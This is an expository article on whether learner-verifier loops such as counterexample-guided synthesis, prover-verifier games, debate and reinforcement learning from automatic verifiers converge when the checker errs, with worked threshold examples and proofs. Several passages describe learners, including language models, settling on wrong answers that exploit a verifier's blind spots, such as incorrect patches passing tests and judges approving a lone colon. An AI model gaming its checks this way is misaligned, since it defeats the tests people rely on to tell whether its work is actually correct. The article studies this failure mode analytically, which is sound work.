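# Do learner-verifier loops converge when the verifier can be fooled?

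## What a learner-verifier loop is, and the ways it can end

A learner-verifier loop produces answers using two components. The learner proposes a candidate, such as a program, a proof or an answer to an exam question. The verifier checks the candidate and accepts or rejects it. The learner changes in response to the check and proposes again. Researchers in program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs from a description of what they should do) have used such loops since the 2000s, and developers now train large language models in much the same way.

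The method relies on checking an answer often being easier than finding one. An untrusted learner can then produce a trustworthy answer if the verifier is right, but often the verifier is wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from one widely used benchmark, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect software patch that passed the tests. It also reports that some language models acting as judges approved a response consisting of a single colon. Over many rounds, a mistaken verifier may only slow the loop down, but it may also make the loop cycle or settle on a wrong answer that passes.

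### Counterexample-guided synthesis

The simplest loop to analyse is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) described the algorithm for a setting in which a programmer writes a program with holes, plus a separate specification, and the computer fills the holes. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. The learner proposes a candidate that gives the right output on every example stored so far.
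2. The verifier searches for an input on which the candidate breaks the specification.
3. If the search finds one, that input (the counterexample) goes into the store, and the loop returns to step 1.
4. If the search finds none, the loop stops and returns the candidate.

Most of the loop's progress comes from the stored counterexamples. Each one rules out the candidate that failed, and Solar-Lezama points out in *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (2018) that it also rules out every other program that would have failed on the same input. This can make the loop surprisingly quick. In the 2006 experiments, it filled in a table of 32,768 unknown bits for the AES cipher, an encryption standard, in 655 rounds and about an hour.

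*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the learner as guessing a candidate from a finite set of points and the verifier as checking it over the whole domain. Any assurance that the final candidate is right therefore has to come from the verifier.

Take a target small enough to follow by hand: on the inputs 0 to 7, output 1 when x is at least 5, and 0 otherwise. The candidates are the thresholds 0 to 8, where threshold t outputs 1 exactly when x is at least t. (Threshold 0 always outputs 1, and threshold 8 never does.) The learner always picks the smallest threshold that fits the store. With an exact verifier, one possible run is this:

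| Round | Stored examples | Candidate | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | fails at x = 2, where the output should be 0 |
| 2 | 2 gives 0 | 3 | fails at x = 4, where the output should be 0 |
| 3 | 2 gives 0, 4 gives 0 | 5 | no counterexample exists |

The counterexample at 2 eliminates thresholds 0, 1 and 2, and the one at 4 eliminates 3 and 4. A verifier that returned less informative counterexamples could make the learner try 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn, but the learner would still reach 5.

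### Stopping and being right

That run is a case of correct convergence, in which the loop settles on a candidate that is right by ground truth, meaning the correctness the designer intends. The definition in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) requires that, from some round onwards, the learner keeps outputting the same program and that this program satisfies the specification. An observer can see whether the program has stopped changing, but can tell whether it satisfies the specification only through the verifier.

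Now suppose the verifier tests only the inputs 0 to 3. The learner climbs as before, reaches threshold 4, and the loop stops. Threshold 4 is correct on every input tested but wrong on input 4. Nothing in the run distinguishes this stop from the earlier one, since in both cases the verifier looked for a counterexample and found none. This ending is called exploitation, which means that the learner settles on, or drifts towards, wrong candidates that pass the verifier. Exploitation requires no cunning, since the learner here only picks the smallest number available.

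Jha and Seshia separate the two stops by distinguishing two queries a learner can make to a verifier. A correctness query gets a "yes" only if the candidate is correct. A counterexample query gets either a genuine counterexample or a blank, which means only that the search found none. Many practical loops use the counterexample query, which is the weaker of the two. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026), a language model wrote heuristics, small programs that guide a planner towards its goal. The checker had 30 seconds for each training task, and a check that ran out of time counted as a pass. This seems to have done little harm, because the finished heuristics kept the desired property on virtually all of the much larger test tasks. Still, some of the training passes may have meant only that the checker found no violation in 30 seconds.

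A verifier can also examine every input and still pass a wrong candidate if the specification is wrong. Solar-Lezama gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in order. For the input [3, 2, 4, 2, 1], the output [5, 5, 5, 5, 5] passes. Requiring every output element to occur in the input rules this out, but [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] still passes.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in a working system. A language model writes access-control policies, the rules for who may do what in an application, and a symbolic checker tests each policy against a formal target built from the written requirements. On 200 cases with independent reference policies, 197 runs produced a policy that passed the checker, and 178 of those policies matched the reference. The other 19, nearly one in ten of the accepted policies, were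 wrong. The checker worked correctly in all 19 cases, but the target contained an error. In 16 of them, the target required access that the reference policy denied.

### Going round, and getting stuck

If the verifier is accurate and the store keeps every counterexample, the learner never proposes the same candidate twice. Each new candidate agrees with all the stored counterexamples, and every earlier candidate disagreed with at least one, so the new candidate must differ from all the earlier ones. *Invariant Synthesis for Incomplete Verification Engines* (2017) proves this for a broad class of learners. The argument fails without the store, because the learner could then return to a candidate that the verifier had already rejected.

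A learner that keeps only the latest counterexample may never converge. In the threshold example, it still reaches 5 and stops if it always takes the smallest threshold that fits, because each counterexample lies at or above its current threshold and so moves it up. But if it can take any threshold that fits, it can alternate between 0 and 8 forever. Threshold 0 fails at input 4, where the output should be 0, and threshold 8 fits that counterexample. Threshold 8 fails at input 7, where the output should be 1, and threshold 0 fits that one. Both counterexamples are genuine, and keeping both would have left only thresholds 5, 6 and 7.

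A loop cycles when it keeps changing and returns to earlier states without settling. If the verifier is also learning, both can cycle. This matters in practice because a language model has no strict store of past failures. Vatsa and colleagues note that it can read a counterexample and still repeat an old failure in the next sample. Their system records past candidates and inserts a warning when the search repeats itself. Pereira and colleagues put all earlier candidates and their failures into each new prompt. Both measures make a repeat less likely, but neither rules one out as a strict store would.

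A loop can also run forever without repeating. Jha and Seshia (2014) observe in *Are There Good Mistakes?* that CEGIS is certain to finish with the correct program when there are finitely many candidates, but may not when there are infinitely many. In Solar-Lezama's example, the learner must find a constant c such that x never equals y + c for any integers x and y. No such constant exists, but for any finite list of pairs, some constant works, so the learner always has a new candidate to propose.

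The last case is a false counterexample. Suppose the learner with a full store reaches threshold 5, the right answer, and the verifier wrongly reports that input 5 should give 0. The learner stores the report, which permanently rules out threshold 5, and moves to 6. If the verifier makes no further mistakes, it will find that 6 fails at input 5, where the output should be 1. The store then contains both 0 and 1 for the same input, no threshold fits, and the loop halts without an answer. If the verifier instead repeats its mistake about input 5, it accepts 6. The full store prevents cycling, but it also makes a single bad report permanent, while a forgetful learner might have recovered.

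### Two kinds of error

A false accept occurs when the verifier passes a wrong candidate, and a false reject when it fails a correct one. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong candidates that pass; the false-reject rate is the share of correct candidates that fail. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine them in a single number, Youden's index:

J = 1 − (false-reject rate) − (false-accept rate)

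A verifier's J is its acceptance rate on correct answers minus its acceptance rate on wrong ones. A perfect verifier has J = 1. If J = 0, its verdicts carry no information about correctness, and if J is negative, it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

The verifier that tests only inputs 0 to 3 passes the one correct threshold and four of the eight wrong ones (4, 6, 7 and 8). Its false-accept rate is one half and its false-reject rate is zero, so J is 0.5. This is well above chance, but the smallest-threshold learner always ends at the wrong answer.

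The rate is misleading here because it averages over all wrong candidates, while the learner settles on one that always passes. Gupta and Joshi therefore distinguish random errors, which are independent of the answer's content given its correctness, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A systematic false accept is exploitable if the learner can find and reproduce its trigger. A learner may benefit from a random false accept once, but it cannot deliberately produce another.

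The literature often describes verifiers as "sound" or "complete", but the meanings of these words vary. In program verification, as Solar-Lezama uses the terms, a sound method never certifies an incorrect program (no false accepts) and a complete one certifies every correct program (no false rejects). In the theory of interactive proofs, where a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a limited verifier, both words refer to what provers can achieve. The verifier is complete if some prover can always get a "yes" when the true answer is "yes", and sound if no prover can get a "yes" when the true answer is "no". A verifier that is complete in this sense may still reject a true claim that comes with a poor proof. Jha and Seshia use "sound" for a verifier whose every reply is correct, which also excludes false counterexamples. The 2006 synthesis paper calls its synthesizer complete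 because it can fill any set of holes that has a solution. "False accept" and "false reject" mean the same thing in all of these settings.

### The same roles in other systems

In a prover-verifier game, both components learn. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reward the verifier for correct answers and the prover for getting the verifier to give a particular answer, whether or not it is true. In one task, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends coordinates, and the verifier inspects that spot. If there is no plus, the prover's best move is to send the coordinates of the most plus-like patch it can find, which a well-trained verifier rejects. The prover is the learner described so far, but the verifier now changes as the prover trains, so the natural question is whether the pair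 reaches an equilibrium, a state in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy while the other's stays the same.

In debate, the learners are two models that argue for opposing answers. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, acts as the verifier and picks the winner. A false accept occurs when the side defending the wrong answer wins. A rebuttal serves as the counterexample, but it comes from a model that is trying to win.

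In adversarial training, the learner is typically an image classifier. An attack procedure searches for a slightly altered image that the classifier gets wrong, and the classifier then trains on that image with its correct label. The attack works like a counterexample query, so a failed attack does not show that the classifier is safe. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) replaces the search with a second network that computes a bound on the worst possible violation. If the bound is low enough, no attack within the permitted range can succeed. This method can produce false rejects, because a loose bound can fail a classifier that is robust.

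Reinforcement learning from an automatic verifier is the best-funded kind of learner-verifier loop. The learner is a language model, called the policy. Rad and colleagues describe each round in four steps. The policy samples several answers to the same prompt. The verifier scores each answer, usually 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The algorithm gives each answer a weight by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. An update then makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. If one answer in four passes, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the accepted answer gets a weight of about +1.73, whether it is right or wrong, and each of the others gets about −0.58.

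Unlike in CEGIS, the learner in this procedure receives a number and normally no counterexample. There is no store, so whatever the learner retains from earlier rounds is in the model's weights. The quality of the check therefore matters a great deal. In programming tasks, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) notes that a verifier that runs only the visible tests can reward code that does not do the job. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) divides the accepted answers to each prompt into correct ones and wrong ones, which it calls "hacks", and both receive the same reward.

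Suppose that, in the threshold example, a policy starts with equal probability on all nine thresholds and the verifier tests inputs 0 to 3. Training shifts probability from thresholds 0 to 3 onto thresholds 4 to 8, but the verifier's tests don't distinguish 5, the correct threshold, from the other four. If all five gain equally, the verifier's score rises from 56% to 100%, while the true success rate rises from 11% to 20% and stays there. A plateau is a stall like this one, below the level that a perfect verifier would have allowed. A collapse is a fall in true performance during training while the verifier's score stays high.

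### What different kinds of evidence can show

A theorem covers every run that meets its assumptions, including runs nobody has tried, but it doesn't establish whether a given system meets them. Rad and colleagues' analysis predicts that wrong answers die out whenever J is positive. The limited threshold verifier has J = 0.5, yet wrong answers survive. This doesn't contradict the analysis, which assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, because the threshold verifier always passes some wrong answers and never passes others.

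Controlled experiments are better at isolating causes, since the experimenter plants the error and knows the ground truth. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) uses 64 prompts and a verifier that accepts exactly one designated wrong answer on each. It varies how many prompts share the same wrong answer while keeping the false-accept rate fixed, so the rate cannot explain a change in the outcome. However, planted errors may be easier or harder for a learner to find than those in ordinary software. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) partly addresses this by training against test suites with natural gaps. On average, the damage stayed within a margin fixed in advance, but close to half of the reward that leaked through the gaps went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that one could have predicted without running anything.

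Observations of large training runs and working systems capture the errors that actually occur, at the scale that matters, but they usually lack ground truth. The verifier's score looks the same in a good run and an exploited one, so these observations include only the exploitation that somebody noticed by other means. Several things have also usually changed at once, which makes causes hard to isolate. Measuring the verifier's error rate beforehand helps only partly, because the generator's outputs shift during training, and Gupta and Joshi found that almost all published error rates come from a fixed set of outputs. In one study they cite, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator, but only 17% once the generator was stronger.

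## Proofs about synthesis loops with exact, limited and lying checkers

An exact verifier accepts only correct candidates, and every counterexample it returns is genuine. Suppose there are N candidates, at least one of them correct, and the learner stores every counterexample. The loop then halts with a correct candidate after at most N − 1 failures, because each counterexample removes the candidate it refutes and never removes a correct one. This bound can be far higher than the number of rounds a loop actually takes. Solar-Lezama and colleagues filled the AES table in 655 rounds, although it had 2^32768 possible fillings. Most of the theory is about how far a loop can improve on the bound, and how much of it still holds when the verifier is weaker.

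### Finitely many candidates

*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) describes a simple improvement, the halving algorithm. The learner keeps every candidate that fits the counterexamples so far and proposes their majority vote, a program that outputs whichever of two values most of them give on each input. A counterexample shows that the majority was wrong on that input, so it removes at least half of the remaining candidates. Starting from N candidates, the learner therefore needs at most log₂ N counterexamples, which is fewer than 20 for a million candidates. However, the learner has to run all the remaining candidates to compute the vote, so the running time grows at least in proportion to N. The majority vote may also be a program outside the original class.

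Jha and Seshia prove that, in the worst case, a loop needs at least as many examples to identify its target as the teaching dimension. The teaching dimension is the smallest number of correctly labelled examples that can rule out every candidate except the target, measured for the target that needs the most.

The proof of the bound treats the examples in a finished run as a set that only the target fits, but the verifier's final "yes" is information too. The teaching dimension is therefore best read as the number of examples needed without that "yes". Suppose a program must flag the one fraudulent record among 1,000, or flag nothing if all are clean. There are 1,001 candidates, and the teaching dimension is 1,000, because only a full list of clean records singles out "flag nothing". Yet a learner that first proposes "flag nothing" needs at most one counterexample, because a fraudulent record,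 if there is one, is the only input on which the proposal fails. The order of proposals also matters, since a learner that tries the records one at a time may need 1,000 counterexamples to reach "flag nothing".

Jha and Seshia show that finding the smallest set of counterexamples that refutes every wrong candidate is NP-hard, so there is no known fast general way for a verifier to choose the most informative ones. Their proof starts from the set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every element of a list. Each element becomes a wrong candidate and each set becomes an input, and a candidate fails on an input exactly when that input's set contains the candidate's element. The fewest inputs that refute every wrong candidate are then the fewest sets that cover the list.

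### Infinitely many candidates

Now suppose the list of records is infinite and exactly one record is fraudulent. *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (Hanneke, Livni and Moran, 2021) uses essentially this example. If the learner may propose only programs that flag one record, the verifier can always reply that the flagged record is clean, and infinitely many candidates remain after any number of such replies. A learner that tries the records in order eventually reaches the fraudulent one, provided it was fixed at the start, but no bound set in advance on the number of proposals covers every case. If the learner may also propose "flag nothing", which is never the right answer, one counterexample is enough, because it must be the fraudulent record.

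Hanneke and colleagues show that such a bound exists exactly when two numbers, L and K, are both finite. The Littlestone dimension, L, is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when the learner may propose anything. The dual Helly number, K, measures the effect of restricting the proposals. It is the smallest number (at least 2) such that any set of labelled examples that no permitted proposal fits has a subset of at most K examples that no possible target fits. If both numbers are finite, some learner makes at most on the order of L × K × log K mistakes, and no learner can guarantee fewer than the larger of L and K − 1. For the endless list of records, L is 1, but K is infinite unless "flag nothing" is a permitted proposal.

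Simple classes can fail this test. Gourdeau points out that the Littlestone dimension is infinite for thresholds on the real line, so the threshold example no longer has a bound if its inputs are real numbers.

Jha and Seshia study a weaker kind of success, in which the learner must eventually settle on the target but need not know that it has done so. They model a program as a set of numbers, each standing for one behaviour, such as an input together with its output. The learner receives a stream of behaviours that the target allows, and the stream eventually includes all of them. The verifier returns behaviours that the candidate allows and the target does not. They compare a verifier that may return any such counterexample with three more restricted ones:

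| Counterexamples returned | Learner with unlimited memory | Learner with limited memory |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest one | Same power | Same power |
| Only those below a fixed size | Weaker | Weaker |
| Only those smaller than an allowed behaviour already seen | Weaker | Stronger on some classes, weaker on others |

Receiving the smallest counterexample gives the learner no advantage over receiving an arbitrary one, because it can find the smallest itself. For each behaviour of the rejected candidate that is smaller than the counterexample it received, the learner can propose a program with only that behaviour. The smallest behaviour whose program the verifier rejects is the smallest counterexample.

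A fixed limit on the size of counterexamples can prevent the learner from identifying the right program. Jha and Seshia's earlier paper discusses a class containing the program that allows every number and, for each number, the program that allows all the others. With unrestricted counterexamples, the learner proposes "every number", and a single counterexample reveals the missing one. If the verifier returns only counterexamples below 1,000 and the missing number is 5,000, it returns no counterexample. The stream of allowed behaviours does not help the learner decide either, because a number that has not appeared so far may still appear later.

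The last restriction in the table imitates testers who simulate a system only for as long as its longest known good run. It fails when the class contains "every number" and, for each i, "every number up to i". If the target stops at i, every counterexample to "every number" is larger than anything the target allows, so the verifier never returns one. (Jha and Seshia's own proofs of these two separations use other classes: "every number above i" for the fixed size limit, and "every number up to i", without "every number", for this restriction. A learner could identify either class from the allowed behaviours alone. The results still hold with the classes used here.)

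The same restriction can help a learner with limited memory. The verifier's replies depend on the largest behaviour seen so far, so a learner that no longer stores its examples can recover information about them. It proposes behaviours already known to be wrong, in increasing order, and records the size at which the verifier stops rejecting them. That size limits how far it must search for the behaviours it no longer stores. A learner with enough memory for a counter would not need this method, because it could test every number in turn.

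All these theorems assume that the verifier answers every query correctly, an assumption that Jha and Seshia leave informal. Even so, the size-limited verifier produces false accepts. For example, it accepts "every number" when the correct set lacks 5,000, although all its counterexamples are genuine. The theorem for unlimited memory shows that neither more rounds nor more memory can prevent such errors.

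### Random tests in place of a proof

Many verifiers only run tests. Suppose the verifier draws inputs at random and accepts a candidate that passes on all of them. Let ε be the error rate at which a candidate becomes unacceptable, and δ the acceptable risk that the loop ever passes such a candidate. A candidate with an error rate of at least ε passes one test with probability at most 1 − ε, and m independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). Dana Angluin's work on learning from queries in the 1980s gives the number of tests for the i-th check:

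m = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

With this many tests, the probability of a false accept on the i-th check is at most δ/2^i. The probability of any false accept is then at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 and so on, which never exceeds δ however long the loop runs.

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first check needs 100 × (ln 20 + ln 2) ≈ 368.9, so 369 tests. Each later check needs about 69 more than the last, and ten checks need about 6,800 in total. These numbers are small, which explains why random testing is such a popular substitute for an exact verifier. Gourdeau gives the general result that if a learner can efficiently identify a class exactly by using an exact verifier and asking for the right output on chosen inputs, then random examples can replace the verifier, and the answer is probably approximately correct.

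The calculation requires fresh tests for every check. If the verifier reuses one fixed suite, the learner's candidates come to depend on those tests, so the argument must cover every candidate the learner might propose. For N candidates, a fixed suite needs (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + ln N) tests. If the candidates are programs that fit in 100 bits, that is 7,232 tests at the same settings. A large neural network can represent so many candidates that the formula gives no useful assurance.

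A more basic limit is that the guarantee covers only the distribution the tests came from. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 passes the first 369 tests about 96% of the time. This does not violate the guarantee, since the program's error rate is well below 1%. But if someone who knows an input that fails chooses the inputs after deployment, the program can fail every time.

Gourdeau's thesis shows that a low error rate gives little protection against an adversary who can alter inputs. For any nontrivial class of functions, no learner working from random examples can guarantee a low error rate under every input distribution if the adversary can change even one bit of each input. A stronger verifier, which searches the whole neighbourhood of each training example for a counterexample, helps. If its search radius is smaller than the adversary's reach, the impossibility remains for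 a wide variety of classes. If the two are equal, Gourdeau obtains algorithms that learn robustly, although for some classes the number of queries has no finite bound unless the adversary's precision is limited.

### A checker that cannot prove some correct answers

Some verifiers err only by rejecting correct candidates. *Invariant Synthesis for Incomplete Verification Engines* deals with loop invariants, which are conditions that hold on every pass through a program's loop and are needed to prove the program correct. For programs that manipulate lists and trees, no algorithm can decide the validity of every formula in these proofs, so the verifier translates each formula into a simpler logic that it can decide. If the translated formula is valid, the original is too, so the verifier never accepts a wrong invariant. If the translated formula is not valid, the invariant may be wrong, or the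 translation may have lost something the proof needed.

The verifier then has no genuine counterexample to return, but it can report why the proof failed. The learner builds invariants by joining basic statements, called predicates, with "and" and "or". Suppose the verifier cannot prove that the proposed invariant holds when the loop begins, and its failed attempt describes a situation in which predicates p and q are false. This means the verifier could not even prove "p or q", so the learner must avoid every invariant that implies "p or q". If the verifier instead cannot prove the final result from the invariant, it reports the predicates that were true, and the learner must avoid every invariant that follows from those predicates together. If the verifier cannot prove that one pass through the loop preserves the invariant, the learner gets one constraint of each type, and its next proposal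 must satisfy at least one of them.

These reports are safe only if the verifier is "normal". A normal verifier that cannot prove a conclusion also cannot prove a logically stronger one, and if it cannot complete a proof from an assumption, it cannot do so from a weaker one. Suppose a report ruled out an invariant that the verifier could have proved. That invariant implies "p or q", so a normal verifier could also have proved "p or q". But the report exists only because the verifier could not prove "p or q". So no report removes a provable invariant. Each new proposal also differs from all earlier ones, so with finitely many predicates the loop must reach a provable invariant if one exists.

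The guarantee is for provable invariants, which may be fewer than the true ones. One of the examples shows how arbitrary the difference between provable and true can be. A program builds the inverse of an array, and the learner has two statements of what the finished inverse must satisfy. The second only adds a condition that is always true. The verifier cannot prove the first statement, but it can prove the second, because the redundant condition leads it to check the right cases. The learner proposes both together, is told that the first is unprovable, drops it and succeeds. Normality allows this because it concerns only "and/or" reasoning, under which the two statements are unrelated.

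The loop can finish in few rounds. If the learner joins predicates only with "and", n predicates give 2^n possible invariants, but an algorithm called Houdini needs at most n + 1 rounds. A prototype built on it found the invariants it needed for all 82 test routines, often starting from hundreds of predicates and using far fewer rounds than the bound.

### A checker that is sometimes wrong

The verifiers discussed so far never return a false counterexample, and a learner with a strict store fails if it receives one. The learner can avoid this failure by counting each report against a candidate without eliminating the candidate. Weighted majority voting, a standard method in learning theory, works this way, and a bound for it can be proved in a few lines.

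Suppose there are N candidates, each with two possible outputs, and the verifier returns at most k false counterexamples over the whole run. Every candidate starts with weight 1. The learner proposes the weighted majority vote, and each counterexample halves the weight of every candidate that disagrees with it.

1. A counterexample contradicts the proposal on some input. Candidates with at least half of the total weight voted for the proposal's output on that input, and they now lose half of their weight. The total therefore falls by at least a quarter, so after m counterexamples it is at most N × (3/4)^m.
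2. The correct candidate loses weight only when a report is false, so its weight never falls below (1/2)^k.
3. The correct candidate's weight cannot exceed the total, so (1/2)^k ≤ N × (3/4)^m. Taking logarithms gives:

m ≤ (log₂ N + k) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41 × (log₂ N + k)

For a million candidates, the learner sees at most 48 counterexamples if all are genuine, and at most 60 if five are false. Each false report adds fewer than three rounds, and the learner does not need to know k. In the threshold example, where one false report about input 5 left a full-store learner with no answer, the weighted learner can return to 5 after a single genuine counterexample. As with halving, the method requires storing a weight for every candidate.

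No similar bound exists for false accepts if the loop stops at the first "yes", because a single false accept ends the run with a wrong answer. If the run contains at most k false accepts and the verifier can recheck candidates, the learner can wait until the same candidate has been accepted k + 1 times, which cannot happen to a wrong candidate. Rechecking doesn't help if the verifier has a fixed blind spot, because it accepts the same wrong candidate every time.

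A false counterexample can also be persistent. The loop then never accepts the right candidate, just as an incomplete verifier never accepts an invariant that it cannot prove. If the verifier never accepts a wrong candidate, the designer at least sees the loop keep running or stop without an answer, whereas a false accept looks like success. Youden's index does not reflect this difference because it gives both error rates equal weight.

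### Neural certificates

Engineers now use these loops to prove that controlled systems are stable. A Lyapunov function assigns each state of a system a number, much like its energy. The number is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves. If such a function exists, the system settles towards its resting point. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) trains a small neural network to be this function. The learner uses gradient descent, adjusting the network's weights in small steps to reduce violations of these conditions on a set of sample states. The verifier, a symbolic solver, searches the whole region for a state that violates any of them. In the paper's worked example, a two-variable system inside a circle of radius 100, the network passed in the third round, after two counterexamples.

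The verifier here is exact, yet Abate and colleagues cannot guarantee that the loop halts. The weights are real numbers, so there are infinitely many candidates, and gradient descent may not find weights that satisfy every sample even when they exist. The learner can also overfit to each new counterexample, which Abate and colleagues say often produces long runs of counterexamples that are close together. They add random points around each counterexample, which often but not always works. With one hidden layer of 50 neurons, the method succeeded in 12 seconds on a circle of radius 500. All five two-layer networks they tried ran out of time at radius 200 and above, although the timings alone do not show whether learning or checking was slow.

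A loop can run forever even when every counterexample is genuine. Suppose a certificate has a single parameter between 0 and 1, the valid values are those from 0.70 to 0.71, and each counterexample shows whether the proposed value is too low or too high. A learner that starts at 0 and moves up by 0.25, then 0.125, then 0.0625, and so on, never passes 0.5, even though each new value fits all the earlier counterexamples. If the learner instead always proposes the middle of the remaining interval, each counterexample halves that interval. The interval always contains the valid values, so it can't shrink below 0.01, and the learner succeeds after at most six counterexamples.

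Cutting-plane methods extend this idea to many parameters. In *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020), Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues keep the neural network as the controller but restrict the certificate to a quadratic form, V(x) = xᵀPx, where x is the state and P is a matrix of parameters. For any given state x, the requirement that V falls at the next step is linear in P. Each counterexample therefore cuts the space of possible matrices along a flat boundary, with every valid matrix on one side. The learner then proposes the analytic centre of the remaining space, a point well away from all the boundaries, so that each cut removes a substantial part of that space.

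This restores the halting guarantee. If the valid matrices include a ball of radius ε, the loop ends after at most on the order of n³/ε² calls to the verifier, where n is the number of state variables. If the remaining region becomes empty, no quadratic certificate exists.

The guarantee does not cover every stable system, because a stable system may have no quadratic Lyapunov function, and Chen and colleagues extend the method only to piecewise quadratic ones. The bound also does not apply if the set of valid matrices is too thin to contain a ball. In every round, the verifier must solve a hard optimisation problem to its global optimum. Chen and colleagues use a numerical solver for this, whereas Abate and colleagues chose symbolic checking because they consider numerical methods unsound.

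Later work has often kept the neural certificate and accepted a cautious verifier. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) certifies that a randomly disturbed system will reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. The verifier checks one point in each cell of a grid and covers the rest of the cell with a bound on how steeply the certificate can change. A loose bound can make it reject a valid certificate, but never accept an invalid one. For a required success probability of 99.9999%, the original certificate has to rise by a factor of a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones. Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the certificate's logarithm instead, which has to rise by only about 14. The verifier can then use a coarser grid, and it refines a cell only if that could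 turn a rejection into a pass.

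## Proofs about two-player learning: settling, cycling and false equilibria

The verifiers in the previous section's theorems follow a fixed rule. In many loops, the verifier also learns, or takes its tests from an attacker that learns, so a candidate that passes in one round may fail in the next. The standard model is a two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. In a simple version, the learner chooses a candidate, the attacker chooses a test, and the attacker scores 1 if the candidate fails and 0 if it passes. Either player may also use a mixed strategy, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that every finite zero-sum game has at least one equilibrium, and that the attacker's average score, called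 the value of the game, is the same at every equilibrium.

If some candidate is correct on every input, the learner can play it and the value is 0. Otherwise the learner may need to choose among candidates at random. Suppose it must leave a flaw in one of two modules, A or B, and the attacker has time to inspect only one. At equilibrium each player picks a module by tossing a fair coin, and the value is 1/2. If each player instead responded to the other's last choice, the learner would move the flaw, the attacker would switch to the module containing it, and they would repeat this cycle forever.

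### Double oracle: a store for each player

The double oracle algorithm avoids cycling by storing each player's earlier strategies. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, designed it for a robot that must cross a building while an opponent decides where to hide sensors. An oracle here is a procedure that finds a best response, the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other player. The algorithm repeats three steps.

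1. Find an equilibrium of the small game in which both players may use only their stored strategies.
2. Search all of the learner's strategies for a best response to the attacker's half of that equilibrium, and all of the attacker's for a best response to the learner's half.
3. If neither response is new, stop. Otherwise add them to the stores.

This algorithm is CEGIS with a second store. The attacker's store holds counterexamples, as before, and the learner's store holds candidates, because the equilibrium may have to mix several of them. In the two-module game, suppose the learner's store starts with a flaw in A and the attacker's with an inspection of A. The learner adds a flaw in B, and in the next round the attacker adds an inspection of B. The small game is now the same as the whole game, so in its equilibrium each player chooses between A and B by coin toss, and the algorithm stops.

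Every round also gives two bounds on the value of the full game. The attacker's best score against the learner's current mix is an upper bound, since the learner can hold the attacker to that score by keeping the mix. The lower bound is the attacker's score when the learner plays its best response to the attacker's current mix. If neither search finds anything new, both bounds equal the value of the small game, so the current pair is an equilibrium of the full game. In a finite game this must happen eventually, because every earlier round adds at least one strategy. On a map of 54 by 45 cells with 328 possible sensor placements, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues took 47 rounds and 8.4 seconds, compared with 104 seconds for solving the full game directly.

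The worst case is much slower. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) uses a game in which both players name a number and the player with the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to name the highest number allowed. But if the stores contain the numbers up to 7, the best response is 8, and once 8 is added it is 9, and so on. With 20-bit numbers and a start at 0, the algorithm takes about a million rounds, although a diagram with a few dozen states describes the whole game. Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice, tens or hundreds of rounds have been enough for strong play even in very large games.

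### What a weak search does to the certificate

The accuracy of the two bounds depends on the searches that produce them. Suppose each search finds a response whose score is within γ of the best possible. If the algorithm stops because neither response improves on the small game's solution, the result is a γ-equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than γ by changing strategy alone. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) gives a similar guarantee for games with infinitely many strategies, where the loop may never reach an exact equilibrium but can stop once it is close enough to one.

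When a neural network trained by reinforcement learning does the search, γ is usually unknown. In *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), one player's oracle searches a finite library of attack policies exactly, but the other's relies on deep reinforcement learning, so the paper calls its result an "empirical equilibrium" and does not certify it. The exception is when the trained defence allows no captures. The number of captures cannot fall below zero, so no better response to those attackers exists. If the measured payoffs are accurate, the result is then a true equilibrium, at least against the attacks in the library.

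That last condition matters because an exact search of too small a set can produce a certificate that looks perfect. In the threshold example, an attacker limited to inputs 0 to 3 finds nothing wrong with threshold 4, so both bounds are zero. Threshold 4 is part of a real equilibrium, but the equilibrium belongs to a game in which the attacker has four tests instead of eight.

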